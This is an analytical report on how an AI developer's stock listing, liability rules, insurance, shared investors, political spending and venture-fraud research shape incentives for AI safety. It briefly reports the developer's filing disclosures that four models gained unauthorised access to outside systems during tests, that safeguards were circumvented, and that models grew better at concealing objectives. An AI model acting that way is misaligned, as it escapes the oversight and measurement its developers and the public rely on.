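### When a safety claim becomes a legal statement

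American law lets people who buy shares in an offering sue if the registration statement contains an important falsehood or omission, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Claims about later statements are harder to win, because investors must usually show intent or recklessness. Investors in private companies can sue for fraud too, but a listing creates many more shareholders and a public price for calculating their losses.

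Lawyers therefore have good reason to add warnings. The risk factors in Anthropic's filing, which set out what could go wrong, run to about 69,800 words. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares this with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. Quantinuum's second place suggests that length is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is.

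Courts have allowed suits against companies that described a risk as merely possible after it had already happened. This may explain some of the wording in Anthropic's SEC filing. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company also disclosed that four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. An investor learns more from these admissions than from a general warning that AI might be dangerous.

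### Safety costs and delays in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that commercial success and safety can conflict. It says that it depends on building the most capable models, and that their abilities may advance faster than it can develop and check safety measures. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models have also become better at concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Safety testing could therefore take longer as models improve.

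Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how usage restrictions can cost revenue. The company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to the filing, the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere, however the courts rule.

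The filing describes a process for releasing models but leaves the company a lot of discretion. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that a specialist team examines each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Under a separate company policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" have the final say on whether the risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must both approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks other developers already create.

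That last requirement matters because competitors are the most natural excuse for a hasty release. But Anthropic also tells investors in the filing not to expect it to slow down alone. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will support limits on the pace of frontier development only if they apply across the industry, and it says it will lose to its rivals unless AI can speed up its own development. An investor who read this closely might expect delays to individual models but would not expect a long pause.

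Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic could pay for such a delay. Its cash would cover its computing commitments for well over a year even with no revenue, and customers could keep using older models in the meantime. The financial obstacle to a short delay is therefore more likely to be Anthropic's share price than a lack of cash.

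### What the warnings leave out

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Most of the filing's warnings, which run to 69,800 words, concern the business. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI, a commentary site, predicted that Anthropic would present catastrophe as a matter of regulation, liability and damage to its reputation. The prediction was only partly right, because the filing does refer to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

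In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, the Tufts University dean Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus treats harm to the public only as a possible cost to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions that workers may lose skills they no longer practise. Chakravorti wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" describing who bears these harms. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

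A prospectus is meant to warn investors, so its lawyers can reasonably leave out harms that will never cost the company money. A profit-seeking developer also has the least reason to prevent these harms. Anyone who uses Anthropic's prospectus to judge its safety will therefore learn least about the harms the company is most likely to neglect under financial pressure.

SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, against 93 of 335 for Anthropic, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX's 38 pages also had to cover rockets and satellites. The difference may reflect how central AI is to each business, or Anthropic's habit of talking about danger, and it doesn't establish which company takes more care. The shareholder group that complained about SpaceX's filing was worried that it left out the departure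 of xAI's co-founders, an omission that a longer list of general warnings would not have fixed.

### Quarterly pressure and the price of a broken promise

A listing probably replaces some venture pressure with pressure to meet quarterly expectations, but less at Anthropic or SpaceX than at a company whose shareholders can remove its leaders. Anthropic's founders control just over half of the general vote, and Musk controls far more of SpaceX's, so they can miss expectations for a quarter and keep their jobs. They may still dislike a falling share price, since it makes hiring and fundraising more expensive and reduces their own wealth. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit revenue, so at least some shareholders will be looking for these effects.

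Legal liability gives a listed developer a reason to keep specific promises. If Anthropic had already stopped examining models before their release by the time it sold its shares, and the share price fell when this became known, buyers could sue over the filing's description of the practice. A promise to decide "case by case" is much harder to break. Shareholders also have little to sue over if a model harms the public without hurting the share price.

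Enforcing the trust agreement is harder still for outside investors. Sharma reports that they must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year before they sue, and keep that stake throughout the case. A stake that size would cost roughly $100 billion at the offer price, judging by the reported stakes of the founders and large partners. Investors who first bought shares in the offering cannot qualify before November 2027.

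Liability may also lead companies to promise less. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". To limit its liability, a company could improve its testing or stop describing it. Comparing each annual report with the original filing would show which commitments had become vaguer.

By early December, Anthropic had traded for just over two weeks and had not published a full quarter's results as a listed company. Existing shareholders often have to wait months before selling, so the early price may not reflect their later sales. SpaceX has been listed for nearly six months, but its share price also depends on rockets and satellites. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the "real test" will come when serving the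 public becomes costly. For a listed developer, that could be the first time it misses a quarterly revenue forecast because it held back a model.

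## Harm that falls on outsiders: limited liability, insurance and shared investors

A share price reflects harm to the public only if the company may have to pay for it, through lost customers, fines or damages. People who own no shares can still sue a developer whose model injures them, and the threat of damages should make the developer more careful. But a company can't pay more than it has, and limited liability means its shareholders don't have to pay the rest. An investor who paid $20 million for shares can lose no more than that, whether the harm comes to $100 million or $100 billion.

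### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this limit affects behaviour. A person or company is judgment-proof if it can't fully pay the damages it owes. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were for $30,000. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm and spend too little on running it safely.

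Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm and *y* the most the company can lose. Society does best when *x* + *p(x)h* is as small as possible. A company that must pay for any harm it causes, and considers only its own costs, will instead minimise

*x* + *p(x)* × min(*y*, *h*)

In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend $30 million to cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The table shows what this reduction is worth on average, both for that harm and for a $5 trillion harm.

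| Who benefits | $10 billion harm | $5 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with $2 billion to lose | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer with $50 billion to lose | $50 million | $250 million |
| Developer with $1 trillion to lose | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Society | $50 million | $25 billion |

For the $10 billion harm, the smallest developer declines the measure, although society would gain $20 million after paying for it. The other two would bear the full harm, so they accept. For the $5 trillion harm, limited liability reduces what even the largest developer would spend. The two larger developers would still spend $30 million, but the one with $50 billion would refuse any measure costing more than $250 million, and the one with $1 trillion would refuse anything above $5 billion.

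These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that this gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because taking reasonable care removes all its liability. If a court would regard the $30 million measure as reasonable care, a developer needs only $3 billion at stake to choose it, compared with $6 billion under strict liability. But courts often judge care by industry practice, so the standard can be low if the whole industry is careless.

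### Whether high valuations improve care

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many startups probably could not. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might have raised the money from investors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic held $131 billion by October 2026, before its listing, which is more than six times the $20 billion. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which each raised $2 billion rounds in 2025, are closer to the smallest developer in the example.

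A valuation overstates what victims could collect. A company worth $1 trillion can normally raise $20 billion by selling new shares, but the disaster that creates the liability may also deter investors from buying them. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, so if it went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with victims for its remaining assets.

Even a wealthy developer doesn't have to pay for harm if victims can't prove their case in court. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the developer can blame the criminal or argue that another model would have given the same help. If victims of the $10 billion harm have only a 50 percent chance of winning, the measure is worth $25 million to the developer with $50 billion to lose, and that developer declines it.

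Trout expected the judgment-proof problem to be the industry's main distortion but concluded that it was not. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for market share matters more to them. The guess points to a drawback of high valuations, which give shareholders more to lose in a disaster but also more to lose if growth slows. A $1 trillion valuation should therefore make a developer more careful about provable harms in the tens of billions of dollars, but it should do less to make the developer careful about rare disasters that seem remote compared with next year's revenue.

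### What else is in the portfolio

The hypothetical fund in the earlier example could accept one company's failure because it held nineteen others. That reason no longer applies if the failure also damages the rest of the portfolio.

Diversification can make an investor more cautious than the company it invests in. Suppose a fund owns a tenth of the developer with $2 billion to lose, a stake worth $200 million, and $3 billion of shares in other AI companies. Its share of the cost of the $30 million safety measure is $3 million. If a disaster would destroy only the developer, the measure saves the fund $1 million on average, so the fund would rather skip it. But if a backlash would also cut the value of its other AI shares by a fifth, the disaster would cost the fund $800 million. The measure then saves the fund $4 million on average, so the fund should press the developer to spend the money.

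The measure is worth less to the fund, however, if customers move to a rival that the fund also owns. If the fund's other shares gain $100 million, that offsets half of its loss, and the measure is worth only $500,000 to it. This may happen after an ordinary scandal at one developer, but it would not happen after a catastrophe that turns the public or the government against AI.

Nuclear power has had catastrophes of the second kind. Trout recounts how the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 damaged the whole industry in America and Japan, and helped anti-nuclear movements in other countries. American plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. The shared risk also gave them a reason to keep secrets. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer,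 damaging information about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

The investors with the broadest exposure are often the limited partners. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. A limited partner such as a pension fund would lose money in that slowdown because it owns shares across the economy. But limited partners take no part in running a venture fund, and its managers' carry doesn't shrink when a pension fund's other investments fall.

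### Investors in rival developers

In October 2024, according to press reports, OpenAI asked its investors not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Many of the largest investors now back several developers anyway. The table lists publicly reported investments. Private investors can sell without announcing it, so some of these stakes may have shrunk.

| Investor | Developers it has invested in | Other interests |
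|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | Sells cloud computing; builds its own models |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | Sells chips to most developers |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Sells cloud computing; builds its own models |
| Alphabet | Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | Owns Google DeepMind; sells cloud computing |
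| Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | Invests in many companies that use AI |
| Sequoia Capital | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence | Invests in many companies that use AI |
| MGX | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Supports Abu Dhabi's plans for AI |

In theory, investors that hold stakes in rival developers should dislike a race between them. Suppose two developers compete for a $100 billion market and the winner takes all of it. Each founder wants to hurry because the loser gets nothing. An investor that owns a tenth of each company gets $10 billion whoever wins, so it gains nothing from haste that only changes the winner. It would prefer both developers to finish their safety tests.

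Research on common ownership, in which the same investors own shares in competing companies, gives some support to this idea. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent, which suggests that airlines with the same owners competed less. Other economists reanalysed the data and disputed the result.

Drug startups are a closer comparison. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor found that venture investors with stakes in competing drug startups held back projects, withheld money and redirected research at the startups that had fallen behind. This saves investors from paying twice for similar work. If AI investors did the same, they would close or redirect the weaker laboratories, which would leave fewer competing developers but wouldn't necessarily slow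 the leader. Ofer Eldar and Jillian Grennan's *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (2024) found that sharing investors with others in the same industry helped startups raise more money and fail less often.

AI investors have so far mostly spread their money across rival companies, and few of them could order a slowdown. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic, for example, generally carry no votes. US competition law restricts people from sitting on the boards of rival companies at the same time, and an investor who arranged for two rivals to delay their models could face an antitrust case. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell computing power to AI companies, so a slowdown could reduce their sales.

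*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that investors have bet so much on speed that they won't let developers slow down. That seems too strong for a short delay, since a shared investor loses little if all its companies wait together. Shared investors would help most by supporting a rule that binds every developer at once, because then no company would fall behind the others.

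### Liability insurance and its exclusions

An insurer also has money at stake in several companies' accidents and can demand precautions before it offers cover. But a judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy enough insurance. A policy covering the whole $10 billion harm in the example would cost at least $100 million, the insurer's expected payout. Without insurance, the developer with $2 billion to lose faces an expected loss of only $20 million. The other $80 million would pay for harm that the developer could otherwise leave to the victims.

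Actual coverage is far smaller. Semafor reported in 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though people familiar with the policy disagreed about the figure. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered self-insuring by setting aside investors' money for claims. Self-insurance pays victims but gives no outsider a reason to inspect the developer. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cost more than insurers can pay.

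Much existing cover is "silent", meaning that a general policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents. Insurers usually rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time, but three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so one faulty model could produce claims on thousands of policies at once.

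Many insurers are responding with exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, and no state-approved policy to replace the lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI, and a business without cover may ask the developer to bear its losses instead. Sellers notes that Anthropic has already promised some customers uncapped indemnities.

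Exclusions could help safety if they make careless developers lose business. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that companies routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they are insured. But if every insurer excludes AI on the same terms, a careful developer gains no advantage over a careless one.

### Proposals for compulsory cover

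Governments could require developers to buy insurance, as most American states do with drivers. Suppose the developer with $2 billion had to insure the full $10 billion harm. If the insurer could see whether the developer had taken the $30 million safety measure, taking it would cut the fair premium from $100 million to $50 million, so the developer would take it. If the insurer couldn't see this, the premium would be the same either way, and the developer would no longer risk losing its own $2 billion. Compulsory insurance would then make it less careful than before.

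*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to work well when insurers can observe how careful companies are, but may be worse than requiring a minimum level of assets when they can't. However, an asset requirement also shuts out small companies whose work would do more good than harm. In AI, it would favour developers that are already rich.

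Shavell's 1986 article also considers making other parties liable, such as a parent company or shareholders. This reduces risk only if they have assets of their own and can control what the company does. Alphabet would meet both conditions if it were made liable for Google DeepMind. A venture fund with a small stake and no board seat would meet neither very well, and might stop investing if it faced liability.

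Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes. Trout favours a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Members of a mutual share the cost of one another's accidents, so rival developers would have a reason to inspect one another. America's nuclear mutual accepts only members of the industry's inspection institute and uses the institute's inspections to help set premiums. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could benefit from such a requirement.

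Trout acknowledges that critics of relying on insurers have found cases where insurers charged too little to win customers or encouraged box-checking. Three Mile Island's operator had liability insurance before the accident. Under a negligence rule, a mutual insurer with no competitors could prefer low safety standards, since low standards make its members harder to sue.

Catastrophe insurance could also be expensive. Without a mandate, insurers might charge more than 10 percent of the maximum payout each year, or over $2 billion for $20 billion of cover. Even then, the policy would add little to what Anthropic or Alphabet could already pay, so its main benefit would be inspection by the insurer. For larger disasters, Trout and colleagues, who include staff from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster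 happens. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smaller first step, in which governments would buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks.

### Investors' money in politics

Investors can also try to change the rules that decide who pays for harm. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed. The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of the largest models if they neglected safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would discourage innovation and that such rules belonged at the federal level. Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

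Both camps later began spending on elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Its early backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These backers argue that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China, and they want one national framework. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them.

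The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Its supporters argue that voters want protection from AI and that the industry shouldn't be able to outspend everyone who offers it. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want rules for all, because if it is going to pay for safety tests, it is better off when its competitors have to pay too. In November it called for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*).

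Bot Mutiny reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one New York candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in the state legislature. Bores lost in June and said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, although it still had $34 million.

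*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, as did the general election candidate the super PACs spent the most on. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Outside spending rarely decides an election by itself, so the results are weak evidence about what voters think of AI rules.

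An investor with shares in many AI companies has more to gain from this spending than any single developer. If a law would take 1 percent off the value of $10 billion in AI shares, blocking it would save their owner $100 million. But the same investor would lose $2 billion if a disaster cut the value of those shares by a fifth, so a law that lowered the chance of such a disaster by five percentage points would save $100 million on average, enough to cover its cost. Investors who think the chance of disaster is well below 5 percent would expect the law to cost them more than it saves.

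## Compliance and misconduct in venture-backed firms: the evidence from other industries

A safety law protects the public only if companies obey it. Venture backing should reduce rule-breaking if investors mainly monitor companies, and increase it if they mainly encourage risk. There are too few AI developers to test this, but economists have studied thousands of companies with and without venture backing in other industries. They have mostly studied accounting and fraud, where the main victims are investors.

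### Startups accused of fraud

For *Venture Fraud* (2026), Dyck, Fang and colleagues searched court records, government announcements and news reports for fraud accusations against American venture-backed startups between 2000 and 2023. The February version, which gives the most detail, covers 614 startups. A later revision covers 654 and reaches the same main conclusions.

Dyck and colleagues define fraud as an important false statement or omission, such as inventing customers or claiming that a product works when it doesn't. They leave out bribery, antitrust offences and labour violations. Their 614 cases are accusations, and many never led to a finding of guilt. They class 512 as enforced, a group that includes settlements as well as convictions. Courts dismissed most of the rest, and 17 cases appeared only in the news.

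Among startups that raised at least $10 million, 1.85 percent were accused of fraud at some point. The share that allegedly committed fraud in a given year rose from 0.11 percent in 2003 to 0.67 percent in 2021. Over the same period, the rate fell at companies owned by private equity funds and fell or stayed flat at listed companies. Stricter enforcement probably doesn't explain the rise, because it should have exposed more fraud in those groups too.

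### Newly listed companies

Private companies with and without venture money are hard to compare because those without it publish little and attract less attention. Private companies in general also face few class actions, lawsuits that one group of shareholders brings on behalf of many, because their shareholders usually have to show, one by one, that they relied on a false statement, whereas shareholders in a listed company can argue that the statement distorted the market price they all relied on. Pollman (2021), in *Private Company Lies*, counts this obstacle to class actions among the features of private markets that leave room for fraud.

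Dyck and colleagues examined 4,094 companies that listed between 2002 and 2024, which all faced similar disclosure rules and scrutiny. They counted class actions that courts didn't dismiss and that concerned events within two years of listing. Of the venture-backed companies, 8.6 percent faced such suits, compared with 3.4 percent of the others. After adjusting for industry, year, size and earlier revenue growth, they found a gap of 4.4 percentage points, or 54 percent of the average rate.

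Some of this gap may come from volatile share prices, which the adjustments don't account for. Shareholders usually sue after a sharp fall, and a young technology company's shares can fall sharply without any fraud. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues counted only settlements above $3 million, which removes weak suits. But this doesn't rule out volatility, because larger falls in the share price also tend to produce larger settlements.

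### Founder control and crowded ownership

Dyck and colleagues followed 78,852 venture-backed companies year by year to see how each company's ownership and contracts related to the chance that an alleged fraud would begin that year.

| Difference between startups | Change in the chance that a fraud begins |
|---|---|
| Founders control the board | 88% higher |
| Investors' ownership is 10% lower | 22% higher |
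| One more investor than the average of about four | 8.4% higher |
| Share of investors that are not independent venture firms is 10 points higher | 8.4% higher |
| Share of money raised with a liquidation preference above the amount invested is 10 points higher | 15% higher |

Frauds began in only about seven of every 10,000 company-years, so an 88 percent increase means a handful of extra cases a year among 10,000 startups.

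The last row fits the earlier example, in which a liquidation preference led the founder to gamble. A founder who needs an enormous success may also fake one. Only 2.7 percent of rounds had such terms, though, so they can't account for much of the fraud.

Crowded ownership probably matters because each investor can leave the checking to somebody else. In a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Dyck and colleagues write that "monitoring becomes everyone’s job and no one’s job". They count sovereign funds, hedge funds, mutual funds and corporate investors among the weaker monitors. The largest AI developers now get much of their money from such investors.

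These are correlations, and a founder who plans to deceive investors may insist on controlling the board. Dyck and colleagues partly address this by comparing each startup with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference between founders. The results held, but an accused startup's record stops in the year the fraud began, when it usually has more investors than it had at the start. This could inflate the estimated effect of extra investors, which grew much larger in this test. The result for board control is more convincing because founders tend to lose seats as a company raises money, so the same problem should make founder control look safer than it is.

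Ownership and contract terms explained 5.6 times as much of the variation in fraud as founders' backgrounds, measured by education, age, sex, earlier startups and whether they had a co-founder. None of these traits measures honesty, so character may still matter. But an investor learns very little about the risk of fraud from knowing only that a founder went to a famous university.

The finding applies more directly to false claims about safety than to safety itself. A developer that falsely told investors it had run safety tests would be committing much the same kind of fraud as the startups in the sample, and directors independent of the founders would be more likely to catch it. But the finding does not show that giving investors more board seats would make AI developers safer, because investors have more reason to look for invented revenue than for dangers to people outside the company.

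### The frauds nobody finds

Researchers can count only the frauds that somebody discovers:

detected fraud = actual fraud × chance of detection

If 4 percent of the companies in each of two groups commit fraud, and outsiders catch half the frauds in one group and a quarter in the other, the detected fraud rates will be 2 percent and 1 percent. The first group will then look twice as dishonest as the second. This could easily happen with startups, because the famous ones attract more lawyers and reporters.

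Dyck and colleagues include dismissed suits and press allegations partly to capture cases that regulators never pursued. They also predict when a fraud began rather than when it came to light. In cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the frauds lasted 28 months on average. Finally, they adjust for startup characteristics that attract attention, such as age, valuation and total funding, and for missing information about the startup.

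A further check covered only venture-backed companies that had just listed, since all of these face close scrutiny. Companies whose founders controlled the board before listing were 42 percent more likely to face a class action. Companies with more than one class of voting shares, which usually protects founders, were 80 percent more likely to face one. Anthropic and SpaceX both give their founders extra votes, although a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors.

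Detection alone could explain the result on boards only if outsiders caught a larger share of the fraud at founder-controlled companies, and outsiders seldom know who controls a private company's board. However, an investor-controlled board might discover fraud early and deal with it quietly. That fraud would then go uncounted, and the true effect of founder control would be smaller than 88 percent.

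### Booms and hurried checks

Startups that raised their first venture money in a boom were more likely to commit fraud later. Dyck and colleagues measured early-stage startups' valuations relative to the money they raised, for each broad industry and year. When that ratio was one standard deviation higher, later fraud was 27 percent more common. Davis's *VC-Backed Startups Commit More Fraud, and Researchers Think They Know Why* reports that the revised version of the study puts the boom effect at 19 percent.

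A boom may also bring in better or stranger companies, so the February version tried to isolate the effect of plentiful money by using the amount that buyout funds had raised over the previous three years. Pension funds tend to increase their commitments to buyout and venture funds together, for reasons that have little to do with any one startup's honesty. This method gave a 139 percent increase in fraud. Fraud rises after booms under both methods, but estimates of 27 and 139 percent leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

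Aran and Packin (2025) explain in *Due Diligence Dilemma* why investors might check companies less in a boom. Founders with many offers prefer investors who decide quickly and ask few awkward questions. Each venture firm therefore hurries and relies on the others to investigate, and a fraud can pass through several funding rounds without anyone looking closely. Aran and Packin wrote after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose prominent investors had missed its misuse of customers' money.

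Most American venture money now goes to AI companies, so they are raising it under the risky conditions described in these studies. At least one company, the shopping app Nate, has already exploited those conditions. It raised over $42 million between 2019 and 2022 by claiming that AI completed its customers' purchases. According to the complaint described by Nisli, people did much of the work, and engineers secretly processed orders by hand during investor demonstrations. After a news report exposed this, Nate failed to close its next funding round and shut down.

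Of this research, the findings on rushed due diligence probably apply best to AI safety. An investor who doesn't have time to confirm that a product uses AI won't have time to examine how a developer tests its models. But investors who take more time and care might spend all the extra time on revenue and costs.

### Who pays for a fraud

Founders accused of fraud start new venture-backed companies about as often as other founders. Dyck and colleagues matched each accused founder with one of similar age, education and experience who had never been accused. Over the next six years, the accused founders started on average 0.017 more venture-backed companies than their matches, a negligible difference given the sample average of 1.335.

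The result doesn't prove that investors forgive fraud. Some of the accused did nothing wrong, and new investors may have known it. An accused founder who has lost a job is also free to start another company, while the matched founder may still be running the first one. The number of startups also doesn't show whether accused founders had to accept less money or stricter terms. Still, accused founders can't commonly be shut out of the industry, or they would have started far fewer companies than the matched founders.

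Venture firms suffer when they back a dishonest company. Lyu and Shen found that limited partners gave less money to venture firms that had financed a scam startup. These firms then made fewer new investments and screened and monitored startups more closely. A venture firm therefore has reason to prevent fraud both to protect its investment in the company and to raise money for its next fund.

The venture fraud cases show that outcomes can be very different for everyone else. Dyck and colleagues recorded the victims, and a case could have more than one kind of victim.

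| Where the case came from | Cases | Investors were victims | The general public were victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 124 | 89% | 6.5% |
| US Department of Justice | 77 | 69% | 22% |
| Other lawsuits that courts did not dismiss | 200 | 66% | 12% |

The table can't show how often startups harm the public, because the sample includes only fraud cases. It excludes companies that sold a dangerous product honestly, or whose founders sincerely believed the product was safe.

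The law seldom makes venture firms responsible for what their companies do. Researchers who studied lawsuits involving venture firms defend this in a 2026 article on Oxford Law Blogs. They argue that investors who look for very risky companies with very large potential rewards are badly suited to the role the law gives auditors, and that giving them that role might end venture capital in its current form. If they are right, someone other than investors has to protect the public.

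### Evidence that investors improve how companies are run

Older research gives a more favourable picture of venture investors. Hellmann and Puri's *Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start‐Up Firms* (2002) found that Silicon Valley startups with venture money were more likely to adopt formal personnel policies and share-option plans and to hire a marketing chief. They were also quicker to replace the founder with an outside chief executive, sometimes over the founder's objections.

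Hochberg's *Venture Capital and Corporate Governance in the Newly Public Firm* (2011) compared companies around the time they listed. Those with venture backing had more independent boards and relied less on accounting choices to make their profits look better (earnings management).

*Venture Capital and Financial Reporting in Newly Public Firms* (Hass and Tarsalewska, 2016) ran a similar test on American listings between 1980 and 2015. It estimated how much of each company's reported profit came from unusual accounting adjustments instead of cash. In the year before listing, these adjustments were lower at venture-backed companies than at other companies, by 9 percent of the company's assets. There was no clear difference in the two years after listing, so the benefit may fade as investors prepare to sell.

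Hass and Tarsalewska also looked for companies that changed their operations to improve short-term results, for example by offering heavy discounts or cutting research and advertising. Venture-backed companies did less of this before listing by both of the study's measures, but after listing the difference was clear by only one. This is the most encouraging result for AI safety, because a manager who cuts research to raise this quarter's profit might cut safety testing for the same reason. But investors value many venture-backed companies for their growth and expect them to lose money, so these companies have little reason to protect their profits and may be tempted to inflate user numbers or release products early.

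A study by Douglas Cumming and colleagues, summarised by Hass and Tarsalewska, examined internal controls, the procedures a company uses to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. American law requires listed companies to disclose serious weaknesses in these controls. Venture-backed companies disclosed fewer weaknesses than other companies, and their disclosures were more informative to investors. If they had simply been hiding their problems, their disclosures would probably have been vaguer than those of other companies.

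A developer with good internal controls may find it easier to run a safety programme, which requires people to record test results, report bad news to the board and check that staff have fixed problems. Venture investors who insist on proper accounts could help build those habits, though a company with excellent accounts can still release a dangerous product.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies most likely disagree because venture investing has changed. The companies Hochberg studied went public between 1983 and 1994, when investors had more control over startups. Dyck and colleagues found a gap in lawsuits between venture-backed and other companies in 2013–2023 but not in 2002–2012. They used the same measure of fraud in both periods, so a difference in measurement can't explain the change. The timing of the change also fits the shift towards founder-controlled boards. However, the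 lack of a clear gap in the earlier period doesn't prove that the two groups were equally honest.

Venture-backed companies may also differ from others in misconduct because of the kinds of company that attract venture money. Hochberg, like Dyck and colleagues, tried to account for this by using the local supply of venture capital. Companies are more likely to get funding where it is plentiful, however honest their founders are. Dyck and colleagues found an even larger fraud gap this way, which suggests that investors tend to choose the more honest companies and that fraud becomes more likely after they invest. The results would be misleading if places rich in venture money encouraged fraud in some other way, such as through fierce competition between startups.

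The studies may disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different behaviour. Managing earnings often involves legal choices within accounting rules, while the fraud cases include fake customers and products that don't work. An experienced finance chief may be able to stop a startup from recording sales too early but not be able to tell whether its technology works. Judging an AI model's safety tests is more like judging whether the technology works.

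On the most cautious reading, the older studies suggest that venture investors can improve a company when they have the power and time to do so. Investors in the most sought-after AI developers often have little of either, so the studies are better evidence of what such investors could do than of what they are doing now.

### Injuries, recalls and other harm to outsiders

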